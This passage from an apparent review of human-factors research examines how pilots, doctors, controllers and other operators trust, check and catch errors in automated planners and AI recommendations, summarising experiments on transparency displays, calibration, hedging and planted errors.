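*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) describes a more realistic experiment. Twelve airline pilots, 11 of whom had more than 10,000 flying hours, sat at a simulated ground station. In each of six scenarios, two with each display, they had to find landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure. The planner recommended a runway for every aircraft, and pilots could ask it to evaluate other runways.

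Three of the six aircraft were low-risk, with a 0.8 to 1.0 chance of a successful first landing at the best runway. The other three were high-risk, with a best chance of only 0.4 to 0.65. The software recorded whether pilots checked the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation, whether they explored other airports, and whether they accepted the recommended runway.

| Share of aircraft | Basic display | Probability shown, with or without reasons |
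|---|---|---|
| Low-risk: pilot checked the data | about 62% | 28–34% |
| High-risk: pilot checked the data | 65% | 41–44% |
| Low-risk: pilot explored other airports | 74% | 37–38% |
| High-risk: pilot explored other airports | 73% | 76–78% |
| Low-risk: pilot accepted the runway | 79% | up to 95% |
| High-risk: pilot accepted the runway | 79% | 73–86% |

Pilots checked the data significantly less often when they saw a probability (p = 0.015). They also explored fewer alternatives for low-risk aircraft (p = 0.018) but not for high-risk ones. They explored alternatives for about 3.4 of the six aircraft in each scenario when they saw the probability, compared with about 4.4 with the basic display.

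The reasons made no significant difference to checking or exploring once pilots had the probability. This is a little surprising, since the reasons mentioned specific facts pilots could have looked up. With six aircraft waiting, they may have acted on the number without reading further.

The display had no statistically significant effect on acceptance (p > 0.10), although the abstract says that pilots agreed with the planner more as transparency increased. For high-risk aircraft, the reasons may even have lowered acceptance. Six of the 12 pilots accepted every high-risk recommendation when they saw the probability alone, but only two did when they also saw the reasons. The 73% in the table therefore probably comes from the display with reasons and the 86% from the display without them.

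Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to believe the planner's risk estimates but not that it had found the best airport. The form of the explanation may be the reason. A sentence about crosswind explains why one runway has a 55% chance, but the pilot wants to know why the planner chose that runway over another. Pilots had to look up the other airports one at a time to find that out. In a later interview, one pilot suggested a method for choosing airports that was effectively the one the planner already used.

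Trust again rose across the three displays and was highest when the display included reasons. A separate report on trust in the same simulation lists 13 pilots instead of 12, but it gives the same test result and describes the same sessions, so the research on these displays consists of two small experiments, not three.

That report also found that pilots trusted the planner less with the basic display if they had already used a fuller one. Part of the difference in trust may therefore reflect disappointment at losing information. Pilots who had only used the basic display might have trusted the planner more.

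### What less checking could cost

In the 2016 simulation, the planner always recommended the runway that its own risk calculation rated best, and the researchers planted no errors for pilots to find. By that measure, a pilot who accepted every recommendation without checking would always have made the right choice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether reduced checking would let mistakes through.

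Suppose the planner has no record of a runway closure, and the pilot can find out only by opening the airport's report. If pilots checked as often as they did for low-risk aircraft in the simulation, they would miss about 38 of 100 such closures with the basic display and about 70 with a probability on the screen.

Aircraft that the planner rates as low-risk are a particular concern. If the planner's data omits a hazard, the estimated probability of success will be too high, and the pilot will have less reason to check. The display can therefore draw attention away from cases where the planner has missed a hazard.

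Checking also takes time, so a pilot who spends a minute confirming a sound recommendation has a minute less for the other five aircraft. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the planner is wrong and how often a check would reveal the error, and the experiment measured neither.

The trust scores don't show whether the increase in trust was justified. The same planner produced the recommendations in all three displays, so its reliability did not change when trust went up. The pilots may have trusted it too little with the basic display or too much when the display included reasons.

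Reasons may be more useful when they explain the steps of a plan. In another NASA-funded experiment, published in 2016, pilots had to quickly evaluate computer-generated plans for emergency descents. They saw each plan as a path and as a list of actions. Some lists gave reasons for the critical actions, and some highlighted actions that had to happen in a particular order. The reasons improved some aspects of how pilots reasoned about the plan.

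This benefit does not depend on greater trust. For example, an instruction to turn away from the airport may look like a mistake until the pilot reads that the aircraft is too high to land. The pilot can also see that the turn is unnecessary if the aircraft has already lost height.

### Pilots who did not want to judge the system mid-emergency

For *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight professional pilots, showing them two mock-ups of a diversion assistant and asking how they would use them if a passenger had a heart attack. The pilots rejected the idea that a display will help operators decide, case by case, whether to trust a recommendation, though researchers often hope it will.

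In one mock-up, the pilot set criteria such as runway length or distance to a hospital, and the assistant ranked the nearby airports. In the other, the assistant ran throughout the flight and flagged facts that needed attention, such as a storm on the way to an airport, but never ranked the airports.

The researchers then asked what the pilots would do if the assistant had missed something important, such as a new no-fly zone around the airport that looked best. Seven of the eight said they would use such a system only if they could rely on it. They did not want to wonder whether it was right during an emergency. One said, "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself."

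Yet six of the pilots said they would double-check the system's output, and five said they would make their own decision before consulting it. They may not do so in a real emergency. The NASA pilots, who were under time pressure, checked the data behind fewer than half of the recommendations once they could see a probability.

Zhang and colleagues think the two attitudes are compatible because pilots care more about fitting a tool into their own way of deciding, as they might consult a co-pilot, than about whether it is correct. The pilots therefore wanted to steer the tool, for example by changing the criteria or hiding an airport. They also wanted to know how recent its information was, but none asked how it worked internally.

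Five pilots also praised the idea of using the assistant to plan ahead during normal flight. Airline pilots already keep a backup airport in mind and periodically check that it is still usable. A display that helped them do this would let them examine its reasons and data while they had time, and compare its warnings with what they could see. Four pilots said they would need to get used to the system in normal flight before relying on it in an emergency.

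Five of the pilots nevertheless preferred the mock-up that ranked airports, mainly because it made good options easier to see and its screen was less cluttered. Two preferred the one with warnings. Five said they would like a combination of the two. All of the airline pilots had flown for German companies, and the pilots only watched a demonstration, so the interviews recorded their preferences but did not test which design would lead to better diversions.

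### Learning what a stated confidence is worth

Pilots could skip the case-by-case judgement if they knew from experience how reliable a "90%" from this planner was. Three recent experiments offer evidence on whether people can learn this and whether learning it changes what they do. All three used predictions, such as whether it would rain, so they show how people treat a percentage but not how they judge a plan.

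*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, March 2026) reports an experiment with 200 people. Participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and each person saw one of four patterns of confidence over 50 rounds.

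| Pattern of confidence | Best rule for the participant | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Believe the AI above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Believe it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Believe it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard pattern. The reversed pattern was much harder. Of the people who saw it, 44% failed to learn it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Failing meant being right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds.

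To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which people convert the stated confidence c into their own estimate v that the AI is right:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. With b = 0 and w = 1, the person accepts every percentage as stated. A negative w means the person trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher.

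After each round, the person compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The surprise is g − v, and both values shift in proportion to it:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The learning rates α and β set the size of the shift. On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 65% and a stated 90% to mean about 89%. If the AI then states 90% and is wrong, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59, using the average learning rates for such errors in the group that saw excessive confidence (α = 0.46 and β = 0.05). The person then takes the next stated 90% to mean about 82%.

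People who mastered the reversed pattern ended with an average w of −2.15, while those who did not ended near zero. The second group had therefore largely stopped using the confidence figure, although reading it in reverse would have helped them.

A planner could give some riskier routes a higher probability of success than safer ones. If its map lists fewer hazards in poorly surveyed areas, for example, routes through those areas would get the highest probabilities because the planner has the least information about them. Operators might notice that the probabilities are unreliable without realizing that they should be especially cautious when one is high.

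The experiment made learning unusually easy. Feedback was immediate, the AI was wrong in about half of the rounds, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. An operator working with a planner that is right 90% of the time would have only about five mistakes to learn from in 50 proposals.

Operators get even less practice with emergencies. One pilot whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed had experienced only four or five diversions in 12 years. As with the record of 20 plans described earlier, an operator can learn little from so few results about whether the planner's figures are too high. The display could include a record of many pilots' diversions, which would be far more informative.

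### Whether better calibration changes what people do

Developers can calibrate a planner's probabilities if people cannot correct them. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond to calibration in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*. In one task, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They saw a borrower's details, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, and could change their answer after seeing a program's estimate of the chance of repayment. Everyone did 20 rounds and learned the outcome of each.

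Calibration reduced the program's expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But people did not report more trust in the calibrated program or follow its predictions more closely. The uncalibrated program's errors may have been too small to notice in 20 rounds. Trust was lowest in a comparison group that saw outcomes unrelated to the forecasts, so people could recognise a worthless forecast.

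Nizri and colleagues also tried changing the calibrated numbers to allow for how people weigh probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones:

weight given to p = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value used in the study, people treat 10% as about 17% and 90% as about 79%. The correction reverses this by making the displayed numbers more extreme, so a true chance of 80% appears as more than 90%. In both tasks, people's actions followed the predictions significantly more closely with calibration and this correction than with calibration alone, but their reported trust still did not change.

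This is weak support for using the correction in a planner. A closer match between predictions and actions does not mean the decisions were better, and the study did not report whether they were. More extreme numbers are also more spread out, which can raise a correlation by itself. The group with unrelated outcomes saw similarly extreme numbers and followed them less, but they had 20 chances to learn that the numbers were useless.

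The corrected number is also no longer the chance of success. An operator who reads "92%" when the true figure is 80% would be misled when comparing it with a safety limit or multiplying it by another risk. It would be safer to show a planner's operator the calibrated probability and explain what it means, for example that one such plan in five fails.

### A cautious display that taught people caution

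An AI's percentages may also influence operators' own probability judgements, even after the AI is gone. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a November 2026 test of this with 300 untrained people. They looked at images of white blood cells and stated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one, then judged another 100 and saw an AI's answer each time. In a final test, they worked without the AI or any feedback.

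The AI was about 94% accurate for everyone, but each group of 100 people saw its answers in a different form.

| Display | What people saw | Effect on their own calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Cautious percentages, too close to 50% for such an accurate AI | Improved |
| Recalibrated | Percentages that matched the AI's accuracy, mostly near 0% or 100% | No clear change |
| Categories | "Blast" or "non-blast" | No clear change |

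At the start, the participants were far too certain, giving nearly half of their answers as at most 10% or at least 90% when they were right only about 70% of the time. After seeing the cautious percentages, they gave fewer extreme answers, and their expected calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage points. The recalibrated display was a poor guide to how certain these novices should be, because it showed the high certainty that is usually appropriate for an AI that is right 94% of the time.

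People who saw the cautious display did not learn which cells were hard to judge. Their accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 3 in the other two groups, and the differences between groups were not clear. They seem to have become more cautious about all the cells, not just the difficult ones. Participants took the final test straight after practising, so the study does not show whether the effect lasts.

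The result does not justify making a planner's probabilities deliberately cautious. The participants were learning to judge cells without the AI, whereas an operator uses the planner's probability to choose a plan. If the planner displayed 60% for a plan with a 90% chance of success, the operator might reject it or waste time checking it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* also warns against secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. It recommends keeping the accurate probability available and clearly labelling any altered version meant for teaching.

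Based on this finding, a training simulator could show new operators cautious probabilities before they switch to accurate ones for real work. But the cautious display helped only because the novices were overconfident at first. It might lead experienced pilots whose judgements are already well calibrated to doubt themselves too much.

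## Whether operators catch the planner's mistakes

A cautious operator rejects more of a planner's wrong plans, but may also reject more of its correct ones. Discrimination, the acceptance rate for correct plans minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, helps distinguish caution from skill at catching mistakes.

Suppose a planner makes the same 100 proposals to two operators, and 80 of the plans are correct.

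| Operator | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 of 80 (0.90) | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| More cautious | 60 of 80 (0.75) | 5 of 20 (0.25) | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 |

The second operator is more cautious but no better at telling wrong plans from correct ones. They stop three more wrong plans but also refuse 12 more correct ones. That is better only if carrying out a wrong plan does more than four times as much harm as refusing a correct one.

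The cautious operator makes 75 right decisions, while one who accepts every plan without looking makes 80, despite having a discrimination of zero. In Mercado's IMPACT experiment, discrimination rose from 31 percentage points when operators saw only the plans to 70 with the fullest display.

### Distrust without better plans

Discrimination covers only the decision to accept or reject a plan. An operator who spots a faulty plan still has to repair it. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) tested whether people can do this by asking 247 online participants to check and correct delivery routes. Each truck could serve two or three neighbouring regions, and the aim was to earn as much revenue as possible. A different simulated planner proposed routes for each of four maps. One proposal was the best possible, and the others reached 80%, 60% and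 40% of the best score. The faulty proposals looked plausible, but participants had the data they needed to find the faults.

Participants trusted the perfect planner significantly more than the 40% planner. But their final routes were significantly worse with each of the three imperfect planners than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the faulty proposals, staying too close to them even when they distrusted them.

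Anchoring is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. With the perfect planner, participants could get the best result by changing nothing, but with the other planners they had to find better routes themselves. Their results would therefore differ even if they weren't anchored to the proposals. A group that planned routes on the same maps without a planner would have shown whether a bad proposal is worse than none.

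Other figures suggest that checking added little. Participants' average scores on the four maps ranged from 72.5% to 76.9%, and the four planners averaged 70%. If both scores use the same scale, people improved on the proposals by only about five points. Participants' trust was also only weakly related to the planner's accuracy, which explained at most 6.5% of the variation in trust on any map.

People who said they knew a lot about algorithms trusted the planners more (r = 0.25) and produced worse routes (r = −0.34). The participants were paid online workers who described their own knowledge, so some may have exaggerated it. Still, designers should not assume that self-declared experts will check more carefully.

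Before the task, participants received a written explanation of how the planner worked, a flowchart, a set of annotated example tables, or no explanation. Afterwards they all compared the three kinds. They rated the written one highest for understanding, at 1.77 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.64 for the tables and 1.21 for the flowchart. Forty percent also made it their first choice, although more people favoured the tables in their written comments. Frame and colleagues report that participants trusted the simple written explanation most, but not whether any of the explanations improved checking. All three described the planner's general method, so participants could not use them to see what was wrong with a particular route.

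### Plans written by a language model

An explanation of the particular plan can help more, at least when it is reliable. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a classical solver with GPT-4o on a task in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. The 30 participants judged two plans from each of four planners. The solver's plans were always correct, and half of GPT-4o's were wrong.

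| Planner | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | Trust afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical solver | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanations | 1.76 | No significant difference from the model alone |
| Language model with refinement | 1.38 | 4.45 |

Explanations significantly improved people's judgements of the language model's plans (p = 0.02). The averages are consistent with 29 participants, not 30, which would mean that people gave seven more correct answers out of 58 with explanations.

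But the researchers prepared these explanations by hand, and each one included whether the plan was right. One read, "This plan is wrong because the robot misses the steps of moving ball4", and also named the rooms. Participants read the explanation before deciding whether to accept the plan. The experiment therefore shows that a correct verdict with a reason helps, and a separate plan checker could supply both. It does not show that a language model's own reasons would help, since they are unlikely to include a mistake the model failed to detect. Even with the verdict on the screen, people misjudged about one plan in eight.

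In the refinement version, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the same model rewrote everything from there. Trust was higher and accuracy lower than with the model alone, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest people may have assumed that a revised plan was a corrected one. With two plans per person, this is only a hypothesis, but it deserves a proper test because operators who plan in rounds constantly receive plans they have just asked the planner to revise.

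Another approach is to make people question a plan before they accept it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Some participants had to name an assumption behind one of the steps, and others had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. The remaining groups did both exercises or neither.

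People who named an assumption overlooked fewer faults than those who considered a failed step (p = 0.008), but no group differed significantly from the people who did neither exercise. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reversed both the order of the four groups and the difference between faulty and sound plans, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong answers backwards in that analysis. If they did, its results would show that naming an assumption worked better even than doing neither exercise (p = 0.002). Until someone confirms the coding error, naming an assumption is promising but unproven.

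### Hedges in the right and wrong places

A planner can also express doubt about particular steps. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) found that whether this helps depends on where the doubt appears. The study used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person described a piece and an AI system chose one of 24 pieces and placed it on a board the person could not see. The 210 participants took that person's position and decided whether to accept each placement. Each of five groups saw a different version of the same exchanges.

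| What participants saw | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
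| The original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

The original messages were often vague and sometimes just repeated the request, so people accepted wrong placements as readily as correct ones. Precise descriptions let people compare the chosen piece with the one requested, which reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and barely affected acceptance of correct ones. A planner can likewise describe each action precisely, for example "drill at the north end of the ridge" instead of "drill as requested".

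The best-placed hedges, or expressions of doubt, reduced the acceptance of wrong placements to 36%, but no real system could produce them, because the researchers added them to about half of the placements they already knew were wrong. In the more realistic version, a hedge appeared whenever the AI's stated beliefs were spread widely enough over several pieces. Of the 42 placements it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the placements were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well.

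When a correct placement carried a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong placements without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because the lack of a warning was reassuring. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is weak, since discrimination between correct and wrong placements was not significantly lower than with the description alone (p = 0.14), but there was no sign of a benefit.

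### Trained people and planted errors

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have planted errors in a planner's multi-step plans and tested whether trained operators caught them. NASA's pilots checked less once they saw a probability, but they had no planted errors to find. The closest recent experiment is in medicine. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients. The doctors examined a mannequin and its charts, prescribed doses of two drugs for the next hour, and then saw an AI system's recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

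The doctors were asked whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would therefore let through 17% of the unsafe ones and 71% of the safe ones, a discrimination of 54 points. The paper's summary gives 92% instead of 83%, but that includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The 29% does not include such requests, so it is not comparable with the 92%.

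The experiment made the errors fairly easy to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time limit, and they had already written down their own prescription, which they could compare with the advice. Users of the drone-alert chat window also wrote down an answer first, but they rarely kept a correct one when the program was wrong, so this step isn't always enough. Some disagreement about the doses was also reasonable. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors in a pilot test agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe labels.

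The doctors did not seem to use the explanations to find the errors. Eye-tracking data from 19 of them show that they looked more at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, but no more at the explanations on it or at the patient's chart. They probably recognised the bad doses from experience, which would not help them catch a mistake that looks normal.

Smaller mistakes are harder to catch. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors when the rating was four points off, but only 29% when it was two points off. The subtle faults in the Air Force's machine-written battle plans may be more like the two-point errors than like an extreme drug dose.

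### Which errors a display can reveal

An operator's chance of catching a mistake also depends on its source, because a display can show only what the planner has represented.

| Problem with the plan | For the rover | Can an uncertainty estimate reveal it? | Can reasons reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risk that the model includes | The route crosses soft sand | Yes | Yes, by naming the sand |
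| A false assumption | The satellite now passes at noon, not 13:00 | No | Yes, if the operator knows the new time |
| A missing fact | The drill overheated yesterday | No | Only if the operator notices that nothing mentions the drill's temperature |
| An impossible step from a language model | An hour's drive on one unit of charge | Not reliably | Yes, if a separate checker supplies them |
| A better plan that the search missed | A timetable that leaves more charge | No | Only if the operator asks about that alternative |

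A language model's stated uncertainty can fail to reflect its errors, even when the model has the information it needs to avoid them. When Poelitz and colleagues gave models vaguer instructions, both errors and stated uncertainty rose. When they instead added pieces that looked like the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% but the uncertainty barely changed. The models often chose a lookalike almost as confidently as they would have chosen the right piece. A planner might likewise confuse two similar landing sites without warning the operator.

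A knowledgeable operator who sees a planner's reasons can spot a false assumption. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) describes sessions in which air traffic controllers watched two planning programs direct simulated flights. The display circled the other aircraft that each program took into account. In one case, the controllers saw from the circles that a program was acting cautiously because a fast aircraft was catching up with a slower one. They rejected this reason because the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing".

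Even with the circles, the controllers could not work out why the same program kept steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. The other program also displayed its complete plans, which one controller called "a lot to interpret". Procter and colleagues did not plant errors or count how many poor decisions the controllers missed, so the sessions show that such a display can expose a bad assumption but not how often it does.

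In principle, the same circles could also reveal a missing fact, because a controller might notice that an important aircraft has no circle. But it is harder to notice what is absent, and in the best test of this, a recommendation made things worse. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator with one of four versions of a diversion assistant. In the last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The assistant favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not consider that other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there and fill it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table on the screen.

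| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of airport data, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints throughout the flight, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group given recommendations alone differed significantly from the group without AI (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test), and eight pilots per group are too few to rank the three AI versions. Still, although the pilots were professionals who knew the assistant's limits and were under no time pressure, most of those given recommendations alone missed a fact that nearly all the pilots without AI either considered or made irrelevant by going elsewhere.

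The reasons shown on the display may have contributed. It marked the slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red, to show why those airports ranked lower. Pilots said the wetness was harmless but found the red hard to ignore. Seven of the eight pilots without AI chose Berlin, and none of the eight with recommendations alone did. The two pilots in that group who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

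### Blaming the wrong step after a failure

If nobody catches a mistake in advance, the operator may discover it only when the plan fails, and must then work out which step caused the failure. Parakh and Feigh studied this with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (March 2026). The analysis covers 26 video-game players, who each played six games of up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser suggested how many of the player's five aircraft to use for defence, and another suggested how many to use for attack. Players made the final choice and saw their result at the end of the game.

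Players scored best when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one while keeping the same approach to defence. They did this much less after a good game (p = 0.002 for the effect of the previous game's result). Attack timing affected the score less than defence did, so players were often correcting the less important decision.

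Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, but they inferred it from players' actions and did not analyse players' own explanations of what had gone wrong. Some players also changed their defence after losing, especially those who had been defending in the way the adviser recommended. The games varied in difficulty and in the quality of the advice, so changing approach may sometimes have been a sensible response to the last game. The "best" defence was also only the one that had scored highest in the experiment.

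The problem is still realistic for planners, because a delay often becomes visible long after the step that caused it. Parakh and Feigh recommend interfaces that show how much each decision contributed to the result, though they have not tested one. For the rover, the display could list when each step was planned to finish and when it did. Suppose the rover gets back to camp at 13:45, too late to send half an hour of data before the satellite leaves at 14:00. An operator who sees only the late arrival may blame the drive. The list would show that the drive took exactly an hour, as planned, and that drilling had finished at 12:45 instead of the planned 11:30.
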